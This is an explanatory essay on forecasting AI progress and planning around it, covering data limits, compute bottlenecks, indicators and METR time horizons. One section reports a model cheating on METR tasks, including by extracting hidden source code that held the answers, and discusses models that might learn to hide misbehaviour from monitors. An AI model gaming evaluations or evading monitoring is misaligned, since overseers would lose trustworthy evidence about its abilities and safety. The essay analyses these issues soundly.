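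Developers have since found more reliable ways to use synthetic data. They now routinely have a language model rewrite existing documents, for instance as tutorials or lists of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested whether this helps when the rewriting model has no outside knowledge to add. They trained a rewriting model on 5 billion tokens of web text and nothing else, then trained a second model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the mixture beat the best result from the originals alone. For the largest model, training on the originals for more than three passes made results worse.

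These experiments are small. The largest training run in the study used about 10²² computing operations, while Villalobos and colleagues expect models to need about 5 × 10²⁸, five million times as many, when the public text runs out. Rewriting also takes computing power. By the approximation that Roberts and colleagues use, training on a token takes six operations per parameter, and producing a rewritten token takes four more if the rewriter is the same size as the model being trained. Training entirely on rewrites would take two thirds more computation per token. Developers who get past the data wall by rewriting text will therefore reach the limits on money, chips and energy sooner.

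Reinforcement learning supplies another kind of data, because a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. According to IEEE Spectrum, AI companies are investing billions in digital environments for this practice. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) finds that the early part of a training run predicts the rest well, but that different methods level off at different ceilings. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models which predict text better before reinforcement learning perform better after it. Practice therefore builds on what a model has learned from text, so a shortage of text could still limit what practice can achieve.

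For mathematics and programming, the data wall now looks like a delay that developers can largely avoid. There is less evidence that they can avoid it for work such as management or legal strategy, where nobody has an automatic way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### When research gets harder

In many economic models, a technology's growth rate equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applies this to Moore's law, the doubling of chip density about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each one contributes about an eighteenth as much to growth. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in productivity at 6.8 percent a year, which halves it about every ten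 years.

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling added far more density than the first, and it is hardly surprising that it took more people. Constant exponential growth need not be the norm, but forecasters who extend exponential trends assume it, so they need to know how fast research effort must rise to sustain it.

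Genewein and colleagues reply that AI could supply the effort. Training more human researchers is expensive and takes years, but a company with an AI system capable of doing the research could run 18 times as many copies within hours by moving computing power from other work, or within weeks by installing more. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the company could run that many copies at the same cost after little more than a year.

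This comparison is a little too favourable, because AI algorithms improve much faster than chips did. Chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each doubling required roughly 15 percent more researchers. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, it doubles about 1.6 times a year. If each of those doublings also required 15 percent more research effort, AI companies would need about 25 percent more effort each year to keep up the pace. A tenfold yearly increase in artificial researchers would far exceed that. Nobody knows whether AI research is getting harder at the same rate as chip research, but it would have to get harder much faster to cancel the gain.

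More direct estimates also favour the reply, though less strongly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a ratio, r, which is above 1 if growth in research labour outweighs diminishing returns once AI does all the research. It cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, based on limited data. All these calculations are weakened by covering only thinking and not the experiments that artificial researchers would still have to run.

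### Compute as a limit on automated research

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask what would happen if AI could do all the thinking in AI research while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better algorithms would let a company run more artificial researchers, who would find still better algorithms. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating, depends on how well extra thinking makes up for a shortage of experiments.

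Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let L be the amount of thinking and K the computing power for experiments. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

(½Kˢ + ½Lˢ)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows what happens when K stays at 1 and L grows from 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the thinking | Effort with 1,000 times the thinking |
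|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, unlimited thinking can at most double research effort, because researchers end up waiting for experiments. Any value below 1 creates a similar ceiling. An explosion could then happen only if each improvement made the next so much easier to find that even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. When σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and an explosion is possible if diminishing returns are not too strong.

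The estimate of σ uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, computing power and researchers are good substitutes. The estimated σ was 2.58, well above 1.

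Whitfill and Wu then counted the near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of measuring its raw computing power. As AI models grow, testing ideas at a realistic scale takes larger experiments, and each can cost more even while computing gets cheaper. With this measure, σ came out at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero means that more researchers without more large experiments would produce no progress.

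Neither estimate settles the question. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which is a serious problem for an estimate that depends on that number. They also estimated many of the salaries from job postings and similar sources. The first estimate has better data, but allowing for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which should not have happened if that estimate were right.

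Later work has not resolved this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds shortages of human labour and training compute as possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute out of its model, so it cannot show whether a shortage of such compute would prevent an explosion.

A value of σ below 1 would block an explosion driven by software alone, but chips would continue to improve and companies would continue to buy them, so AI research could still advance as fast as computing power allowed. The same bottleneck can therefore be a blocker for the fastest version of recursive improvement but only a friction for scaling. Researchers might also get around it by learning more from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-time gain would not be enough, and AI would have to keep getting better at predicting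 the results of large experiments from small ones.

### The record of predicted limits

Experts have often put a limit in the wrong place. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) studied optical lithography, in which chipmakers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The smallest pattern a machine can print depends on the wavelength of the light, the size of the lens (its numerical aperture) and a constant, k, that reflects the materials and optics:

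smallest feature = k × wavelength / numerical aperture.

In the late 1970s, experts took k as 1 and the largest practical aperture as 0.167. They thought chipmakers would struggle to use light with a wavelength below 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). These values gave a limit of 1.44 microns, and the experts expected X-rays or electron beams to take over before the end of the 1980s.

The formula was correct, but experts were wrong to treat two of its inputs as fixed. Lens makers raised the aperture to about 0.43. New light-sensitive materials and more skilled users brought k down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in research laboratories. With k at 0.5 and the same wavelength, the limit falls from 1.44 to 0.28 microns. The old limit on lens size came partly from what chipmakers wanted. Larger lenses keep the image sharp over a smaller depth, and chipmakers had insisted on a depth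 three times the size of the smallest feature. As they improved their own processes, they could work with a smaller depth.

By 1994 experts had moved their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected a replacement within three or four years. They were wrong again, because chipmakers went on to print far smaller features with ultraviolet light from lasers. Extreme ultraviolet machines, which use a much shorter wavelength, were not used in mass production until about 2019.

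Henderson chose lithography because it had outlived its predicted limits, so the case does not show how often such predictions fail. Progress does sometimes stall, as it has with the speed of passenger aircraft, which has hardly increased since the 1960s. But the lithography case suggests that an analyst can check a claimed limit by listing the inputs behind it and asking which are fixed by physics and which reflect current practice. The first estimate of the data wall changed for a similar reason, when developers found they could reuse text more than they had thought.

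Companies made the opposite mistake with self-driving cars. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully autonomous cars in a ride-hailing service by 2021. Argo AI, the venture Ford backed to develop the technology, closed in 2022. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. It has since expanded city by city.

Companies could demonstrate a car that handled ordinary traffic long before they could show that it was safe in rare situations. People in the United States drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death. A company's cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without killing anyone to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The need for this evidence delayed driverless cars but did not block them. A planner who based a forecast on the first successful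 demonstrations would have expected them far too soon. There could be a similar delay between developing an AI system that usually completes a task and developing one that a hospital would trust to do it unsupervised.

### Adoption as a friction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this gap central to their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products. They argue that adoption takes longest because people have to learn new habits and organisations have to change their procedures, contracts and rules. Where mistakes are dangerous, the need to prove safety slows adoption further. Factory owners needed decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. On this view, even a sudden advance in the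 laboratory would change the economy gradually. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility seriously and describe a future in which AI's effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and society has time to adjust.

Adoption data partly support this, since adoption lags far behind benchmark scores. According to Todd's review, people still did less than 6 percent of work tasks with AI help at the end of 2025, with no large effect on the wider economy. But that share and the revenue of the leading AI companies were both higher than forecasters had expected.

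The main reply is that some of the most important uses of AI do not depend on widespread adoption. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change how they work. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. They agree that institutions adapt slowly, but think this makes rapid progress more dangerous. They cite the American drug regulator, which held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. If research ran ten times faster, ten times as much would change during a delay of the same length.

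Which argument matters more depends on what the planner is preparing for. A ministry retraining office workers can reasonably give adoption a lot of weight, because jobs change only when employers change how they work. But an agency defending power stations against AI-assisted attacks cannot, because a few early users could do the damage.

### Slowing down on purpose

An analyst cannot work out the size of the last friction in the table by studying the technology, because it depends on how much people decide to slow progress. Genewein and colleagues think that a serious accident, misuse or public anger could lead governments to restrict AI development. Some governments already have or are developing compulsory tests before release, requirements to report incidents, and rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power. Companies can also hold back, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when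 they paused some of their training in 2026. Rivalry discourages such restraint, because a country that slows down alone may lose ground to others, and developers may move to places with weaker rules.

People base these decisions partly on forecasts, so a forecast can change the outcome it describes. Henderson cites research on disk drives which found that predicted limits became self-fulfilling inside companies because managers moved money to competing technologies. A widely believed forecast that AI progress is about to stall could likewise drive away the investment that would have kept it going. A forecast that AGI is close could attract more investment and bring it closer, or alarm governments into delaying it.

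A forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2035 if nobody does anything, and governments respond to forecasts in a way that lowers this chance by half a point for each percentage point published. Publishing 60 percent would lower the true chance to 30 percent, but publishing 40 percent would lower it by 20 points to 40 percent, so the forecast would be correct. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a forecast exists when people's reaction varies continuously with the published figure.

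A forecast that stays accurate after publication may not exist when people react at a threshold. Suppose a government will impose a pause if the published chance is above 50 percent, and the pause would reduce the true chance from 60 to 20 percent. A forecast above 50 percent causes the pause and turns out too high, while a forecast of 50 percent or less causes no pause and turns out too low. The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing both numbers, 60 percent without a pause and 20 percent with one, and the government can then base its decision on the first. Assessors can later score the forecast that matches what the government did, so the forecaster is not penalized because the government acted on the warning.

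## Choosing indicators and updating on them

After putting probabilities on the pathways and judging the frictions, a planner needs indicators to keep the forecast up to date. Almost anything that changes over time could be an indicator, from a benchmark score to the price of electricity, so the planner needs some way to choose.

### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator has to distinguish between the pathways. Spending on data centres is a poor indicator, because AI companies would build them whether progress came from larger models, groups of agents or AI that improves AI. The share of AI research done without human help is a better one, because it has to rise early if progress comes from AI that improves AI, but could stay low for years on the other pathways.

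A useful indicator also has to be measurable and appear early enough for someone to act on it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews in which researchers named milestones that would change their minds. They mentioned coding ability most often. One wanted to see a system write 10,000 lines of code without an error, which anyone with access to the system could check. Another would look for AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive. That is much harder to check, given that current estimates of the speedup for programmers alone range from 1.04x to 4x. Two interviewees named a decision by AI companies to keep their models for their own research, which would also hide many of the other indicators from outsiders.

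A biased measure can still reveal a trend. The speedup estimate of 4 came from Anthropic's employees, who had estimated 1.25 seven months earlier. Lifland and colleagues consider the rise informative unless the employees also exaggerated more the second time.

Finally, an indicator should be hard to game. AI developers compete on benchmark scores, and training a model on tasks like those in the test can raise its score without making it much better at anything else. This can happen without any dishonesty, because a company that wants its model to be good at programming will collect programming tasks anyway, and some of them will resemble the test.

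### How far one reading should move a forecast

Suppose a planner gives a fast pathway a 20 percent chance of succeeding, and an indicator would appear in 80 percent of the cases where it succeeds and 30 percent of the slower ones. Out of 100 equally likely cases, the indicator appears in 16 of the 20 fast ones and 24 of the 80 slow ones. If the planner sees the indicator, 40 cases remain possible and 16 of them are fast, so the probability of the fast pathway rises from 20 to 40 percent.

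The same calculation is quicker with odds. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The planner multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the indicator in a fast world divided by the chance of seeing it in a slow one:

(1/4) × (0.8/0.3) = 2/3.

Odds of 2 to 3 are a 40 percent chance.

People judging an indicator tend to consider how well it fits the fast pathway and overlook how often it would also appear in slow worlds. If the indicator appeared in 60 percent of slow worlds instead of 30 percent, seeing it would raise the probability of the fast pathway to only 25 percent.

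If the indicator fails to appear, that is also evidence. It is missing from four of the 20 fast worlds and 56 of the 80 slow ones, so its absence lowers the probability of a fast world from 20 to about 7 percent. A planner who revises the forecast only when something happens will become steadily more convinced that change is near. The planner can avoid this by setting a date by which the indicator ought to have appeared and lowering the forecast if it hasn't.

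An indicator that would change the forecast a lot may still be a poor one to watch if it is unlikely to occur. Suppose an event happens in 2 percent of fast worlds and 0.1 percent of slow ones. Seeing it would raise the probability of a fast world from 20 to 83 percent, but it has less than a 0.5 percent chance of happening. Checking for it would move the forecast by an average of 0.6 percentage points across both possible results, compared with 16 points for the ordinary indicator above.

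### Indicators with a common cause

Suppose a second indicator also appears in 80 percent of fast worlds and 30 percent of slow ones, and the planner has seen both. If the two are independent within each kind of world, the planner multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3 again, which raises the probability from 40 to 64 percent. But if the second indicator appears whenever the first does, it adds no information, and the probability stays at 40 percent.

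Most pairs fall between these cases. The planner should ask how likely the second indicator was, given that the first had appeared. If the answer is 95 percent in a fast world and 80 percent in a slow one, the second indicator raises the probability of a fast world only from 40 to 44 percent.

Planners tracking AI can easily mistake related indicators for independent evidence. If developers train their models heavily on programming, scores on coding benchmarks will rise, AI systems will complete longer software tasks, and companies will earn more from coding tools. A planner who treated these as three separate confirmations would be counting the same training effort three times. Similarly, the three methods in the AI Futures Model produced similar dates, but they are not fully independent. An indicator from a different kind of work, such as robotics or legal practice, would add more evidence.

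### Canaries

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes finding indicators from expert knowledge of how one advance leads to another. Experts first list the milestones on the way to some event, such as AI that can do every task, and then diagram which milestones depend on which. The milestones that support many others are called canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air.

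On such a diagram, an AI that learns from far fewer examples might lead to progress in robotics, science and office work, while a record at a new board game might lead to no other advances. Cremer and Whittlestone cite the training methods behind modern neural networks as a precedent. These methods arguably enabled fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition, so someone who had noticed the common cause would have had some warning of all three.

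They proposed canaries because they were dissatisfied with date surveys, which do not show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Projects that track AI progress collect many measurements but lack a systematic way to decide which ones matter. Cremer and Whittlestone also want canaries to give the public time to debate a technology before its effects become hard to reverse.

They call the method a prototype. It relies on the experts' diagram, so if AI reaches the event by a route the experts did not draw, the canary may never appear. Choosing the milestones that support the most others can also make it harder to tell the pathways apart. If every pathway needs a certain advance, seeing it makes the change more likely without making any one pathway more likely than another. The date of the advance can still help distinguish fast worlds from slow ones. If it would come by 2027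 in most fast worlds and after 2032 in most slow ones, its appearance in 2027 is strong evidence for a fast one.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for ranking indicators numerically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how much each event would raise or lower the probability of the outcome.

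The researchers turned these events into 75 questions precise enough to settle later. For example, one interviewee was concerned about AI taking away people's rights. The resulting question was whether, by 2030, AI systems in any country would do one of several things, such as stop at least 5 percent of adult citizens from voting in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen.

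From these answers, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which is how much learning its answer would be expected to change a forecast. They expressed it as a share of the forecaster's total uncertainty, so a question whose answer would remove all of that uncertainty would score 100 percent. For comparison, they also scored ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

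| Question | Origin | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI deprives many people of assets, votes or movement | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
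| AI passes a strict Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. For questions settled between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not significant. The comparison favours the interviews somewhat, because platforms do not choose questions to be informative about extinction. Only eight people scored the questions, and they made many of their estimates in a minute or less.

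The ranking also shows how two of the criteria can conflict. The most informative question is about AI killing large numbers of people, which is close to the outcome it is supposed to warn of, and it resolves in 2050. Ranking indicators only by value of information would favor some that come too late, so it makes sense to exclude those first and rank the rest.

The method could also be applied to timing. Instead of asking about extinction, interviewers could ask how likely AGI is to arrive by 2035 and which events before 2028 would move that forecast most. Writing 75 questions took a lot of work, though, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that later projects write only one or two per interview.

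### Whether shared indicators bring people together

If two people disagree about the future of AI, it seems reasonable to ask them to name an observation that would settle the matter and then wait for it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2024 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published by the institute, tested how far this could work.

They recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it would. Existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation does not recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were researchers who knew the subject well. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants read, argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours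 on this and the median concerned participant 31. With the study's organisers, the participants came up with about 250 ideas for indicators, most of which would be settled by 2030, and they made forecasts on the most promising.

The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The best shared indicator was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, and a negative one would reassure the concerned group. For a typical pair with one member from each group, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5 percent.

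This was partly because the two groups wanted different evidence. The sceptics would update most on evidence of lethal technologies and of AI seeking power in harmful ways, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment. The groups also disagreed about how quickly the world changes. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450, a difference that no indicator due by 2030 could do much to settle.

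The result probably understates how much indicators could help in ordinary disputes, because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. Participants were also guessing how they would react to future events. Real events during the study moved some of them further than any shared indicator was expected to. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited the response of governments or the public as a reason. One went from 60 to 30 percent. People may be poor at predicting what will change their minds, and the researchers cannot check this properly until the questions are settled.

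Planners do not always need to resolve the dispute. One participant thought that a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon has become one of the most widely used indicators of AI progress. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it to express AI ability in terms of human work. METR first measures or estimates how long skilled people take to complete each task in a collection of mostly software tasks. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes a person t hours, the curve has the form

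chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here h is the horizon at 50 percent success, because the formula gives one half when t equals h. The number b sets how steeply success falls. If b is 1, the horizon at 80 percent success is a quarter of h.

In early 2025 the best systems had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. This figure does not apply to all kinds of work. According to METR (2026), horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also puts one leading model's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes.

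### An indicator that changed a date forecast

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used this indicator to revise his forecast of when AI could fully automate AI research (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research, 2025). At the start of the year he had given a 25 percent chance that this would be possible by the start of 2029 and a 50 percent chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15 and 45 percent.

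Progress in 2025 was faster than before, with horizons doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer record. But Greenblatt had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might take horizons to eight hours by August, and they fell well short. The size of an update depends on what the forecaster would have expected to see in each possible world, so good progress can still be evidence against a fast pathway. Going from 25 to 15 percent implies that he judged the year's results to be about half as likely (a likelihood ratio of about 0.53) in worlds with full automation by 2029 as in the others.

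His forecast for 2033 fell less because the results showed steady progress, which made both the fastest scenarios and an early stall less likely.

He reached the date in three steps. AI would first have to complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability. He gave this a 25 percent chance by the start of 2028, since the length of tasks AI could complete would have to double every 96 days, and he expected it to double about every 170 days. Fully automating research engineering would take roughly another two years, and automating the rest of AI research a further 3 to 18 months. Only the first step had a measured trend, so he could learn little about the other two from the indicator.

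One reader asked whether he was reading too much into a single model. OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run rather than as capable as possible. In that case, a modest result would have been nearly as likely if AI progress were fast as if it were slow, and should have changed his forecast less.

Later evidence went the other way. Kokotajlo and Lifland now assume doubling times of about 120 to 140 days. In April 2026, AI reached a three-hour horizon at 80 percent success. A working month is about 167 hours, or 5.8 doublings longer, so at those rates AI would reach month-long tasks between March and June 2028. That is only a few months after the date to which Greenblatt had given a 25 percent chance. But he also doubted that anyone would have good tests for tasks that long, and this is already a problem.

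### How the indicator wore out

A horizon is reliable only if the collection includes enough tasks that the AI fails. Suppose a system completes 70 percent of eight-hour tasks and there are few longer ones to try. The curve puts its 50 percent horizon at about 19 hours if b is 1 and about 44 hours if b is 0.5. Without more long tasks, METR cannot tell which is right.

In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made estimates for the best models considerably more precise, but newer models soon reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. In early September 2026, METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

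The estimates of how long tasks take humans are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might reduce the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but it does not rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60 percent. The same correction might raise their 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent. A planner who compares horizons at different success rates could therefore mistake an error in the task times for a change in reliability.

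Having few tasks also makes the measure easier to game. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that only 14 tasks were in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 fell. The topics of these tasks were public, so a developer who trained a model on similar work could raise its horizon, perhaps without intending to. A reader replied that the general trend does not depend on those few tasks, since it goes back six years and other data sets show similar growth. This defends the trend well but does little to show whether the newest model has broken from it.

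The measure failed more seriously in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon depended on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

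| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The usual rule of counting cheating as failure may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. But counting those attempts as successes doesn't show whether the model could have found the answer itself. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting range is nearly six years of full-time human work.

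METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI progress. This judgement is sensible, but because it relies on the trend continuing, it is of little use to a planner who watches the horizon for a break in that trend. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

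METR finds the cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer problems, since the model might have learned to hide them. Suppose 20 percent of models are dangerous, and monitoring raises an alarm for 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the safe ones. If no alarm sounds, the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 20 to about 5 percent. If dangerous models learn to evade the monitoring and it catches only 15 percent of them, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only to about 19 percent. Alarms would become rarer, which would look like an improvement, but the absence of one would be almost no evidence that a model is safe.

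### The evaluation problem

Genewein and colleagues expect problems like this to become more common. Evaluators design automated tests around behaviour they anticipate, but capable agents that cannot reach a goal in the usual way will try other ways, some of which the test cannot detect. Genewein and colleagues mention recent incidents in which groups of agents behaved like this, and do not regard them as isolated bugs. A test of general ability needs so much software and so many procedures that it will always contain faults for agents to find.

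Comparing AI systems with people also becomes harder. To extend METR's measure to month-long tasks, evaluators would have to pay many experts to spend a month on each task, or rely on rough estimates of how long the experts would take. Tasks that no person can do have no human completion time to measure.

The evaluation problem slows progress and also makes the indicators of other frictions less reliable. If a benchmark score stops rising at 97 percent, AI progress may have stalled, or the models may have solved every question that has a correct answer. The score would be flat in either case, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the planner learns almost nothing.

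Genewein and colleagues suggest two kinds of replacement. Evaluators could automate test creation, for instance by having one AI set problems for another or by making AI systems compete, but nobody yet knows how to combine such tests into a practical measure of general ability. Evaluators could also use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which have no maximum score, but results come slowly and are hard to compare.

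Evaluators can also link old tests to new ones through benchmark stitching. They use models that have taken several tests to estimate each test's difficulty, then place all the models on one scale. A harder test can then continue the record when models score near the maximum on an easier one. This works only if some models score well above zero on the new test and well below the maximum on the old one, so evaluators have to build the new test before the old one stops distinguishing between models.

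## When it is safe to wait for a warning

Waiting for a trigger is safe only if the warning time exceeds the lead time, so a planner may be unable to rely on even an indicator that is hard to game and separates the pathways well. Both times are easy to misjudge, because confirming a signal shortens the warning and agreeing on a response lengthens the lead time. Suppose a laboratory passes a milestone five years before a technology arrives. An agency takes six months to confirm the result, which leaves four and a half years of warning. It then takes a year to agree on a budget and four years to do the work, so it finishes six months after the technology arrives.

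Comparing averages can also mislead. If the lead time is five years and the warning time is equally likely to be anything from two to ten years, the average warning time is six years, but a planner who relies on the warning will be late in three eighths of cases.

### What waiting is worth

Planners still have good reason to wait when they can. Economists call the freedom to put off a decision a real option, by analogy with contracts that let an investor buy a share later at a price fixed today. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck give the example of a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $200 now. Next year the price will change permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, building now has an expected profit of $600 in today's money. Waiting a year, and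 building only if the price has risen, has an expected profit of $773, so a firm that commits today gives up $173.

Waiting has value here because the firm will soon know more and cannot get its money back once it builds. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a related argument about irreversible harm in 1974. People who leave a natural area alone can still develop it later, but they cannot undo development, so they have an extra reason to wait if they expect to learn more about the area's value. For a technology that could do permanent damage, the same reasoning favours preparing early, because a planner can recover more easily from wasted spending than from the damage.

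Real-options theory therefore supports waiting in some cases and acting in others. Suppose preparation costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100, and a study due in a year will show whether the threat is real, which has an even chance. Preparing now costs 20. Waiting costs 10 on average, because half the time the planner never has to prepare. But if p is the chance that a real threat strikes before the planner finishes the delayed preparation, waiting costs

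½ × (20 + 100p),

which is more than 20 once p exceeds 20 percent. If the planner could repair half the damage afterwards, waiting would make sense up to a p of 40 percent.

Slow preparation raises p. In Dixit and Pindyck's example, the factory opens at once, so the firm loses only a year's sales by waiting. A planner who needs several years to prepare may lose the chance to be ready by waiting.

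### Three planners

Three planners expect the same change, which takes four years to prepare for. Each would lose 100 if it arrived before they were prepared. They share a forecast of when it will arrive, with a median of year 10 and a 15 percent chance of arrival before year 4.

The first planner starts now and pays 20. The change still comes before this planner is ready in 15 percent of futures, so the expected loss is 20 + 15 = 35. The second planner starts in year 6 to be ready by the median date. This costs only 12, because the payment comes later and the tools may be cheaper by then, but the planner is late half the time, so the expected loss is 12 + 50 = 62.

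The third waits for a trigger and also pays 12. Let q be the share of all futures in which the signal comes in time and the planner acts on it. The expected loss is then

12 + 100 × (1 − q),

which is below 35 only if q is above 77 percent. The ceiling for q is 85 percent, because in the other 15 percent of futures the change arrives within four years and no signal could come early enough.

| Plan | Cost | Chance of being late | Expected loss |
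|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 20 | 15% | 35 |
| Be ready at the median | 12 | 50% | 62 |
| Trigger that works whenever it could | 12 | 15% | 27 |
| Trigger that works in 77% of futures | 12 | 23% | 35 |
| Trigger that works in 50% of futures | 12 | 50% | 62 |

The trigger has to work in 77 of the 85 futures in which it could help, or about 91 percent of them. This calculation assumes that the third planner pays 12 in every future, which is a little harsh because a planner who never sees the signal never pays. If the planner pays only in futures where the trigger works, the required success rate, q, drops to about 74 percent, which is still demanding.

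Waiting saves the third planner 8 and each failure costs 100, so waiting is worthwhile only if the planner misses the signal in at most 8 percent of futures, beyond the 15 percent that nobody could have prepared for. If being unprepared cost 400, the limit would be 2 percent. Triggers are therefore least suitable where being unprepared does the most damage relative to what waiting saves.

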